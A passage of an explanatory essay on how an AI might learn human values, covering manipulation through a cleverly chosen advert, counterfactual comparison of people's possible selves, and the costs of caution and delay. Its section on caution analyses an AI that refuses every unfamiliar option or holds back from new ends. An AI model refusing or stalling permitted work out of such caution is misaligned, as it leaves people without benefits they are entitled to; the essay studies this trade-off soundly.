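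Someone might also influence her on purpose. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advert that will lead the viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making them, though no single day looks wrong. The kind of honesty the researchers hope for wouldn't help, because it reveals only causes people can understand, and a plan this clever looks like chance to the viewer. The researchers suggest comparing how the viewer would turn out after each of the many adverts they could just as easily have seen. If almost every version of the viewer dislikes the paperclip future, the AI should distrust the version that loves it.

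They then describe a case where this goes wrong, in which people slowly lose their reason unless the air has almost exactly its present composition. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that most versions of a person go mad, and might conclude that madness is the proper result of reflection. To avoid this, the researchers would have the AI keep people, where possible, in the conditions they are adapted to.

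This makes the familiar range part of the method. That seems sensible, but Nadia's successors may never learn what they need to know about uploaded minds or two-hundred-year lives if they always live in ordinary conditions. If they leave those conditions to learn, their judgements are no longer the familiar kind. Christiano and colleagues rely on slow growth to avoid both problems, and say that their sketch is imprecise and may not be desirable. They also expect that how to ask an AI what people would have thought in other circumstances may remain an unsolved problem, even if the AI answers factual questions honestly.

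### What caution costs

An AI that refuses every unfamiliar option may give up very little or nearly everything. In the example of 10,000 options, leaving out the 100 unfamiliar ones loses almost nothing, because we assumed they were no better as a group than the rest. If their true values varied five times as widely, the best of them would typically be worth about 12.5, and an AI that kept to the familiar ones would still get 3.8. The case for building superhuman AI is largely that some untried options are much better than any we have tried.

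Asking people and deliberating leave those options open, but both take time. Suppose 1 per cent of the people who would want a new treatment die each year. If society takes 30 years to decide about it, about 26 per cent of them will die before the decision (1 − 0.99³⁰). Another drawback of leaving the decision to later selves is that people alive now might strongly object to what their successors choose.

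There may also be pressure not to wait. Plaut expects companies to deploy systems that nobody can properly supervise, which is one reason he studies agents that can't ask for help. Christiano and colleagues' approach requires a cautious AI to acquire resources about as well as its less careful rivals. Otherwise, the people it protects may no longer be able to decide anything.

An AI could keep much of the benefit it would lose by holding back if it accepted new means to old ends, such as new vaccines, and held back only from new ends, such as permanent bliss. Alice's robot couldn't make this distinction because it could tell only that the ground was strange. A more capable AI often could, but not always. For example, the artificial companions that left people isolated after thirty years began as a new means to the old end of avoiding being hurt by someone they loved.
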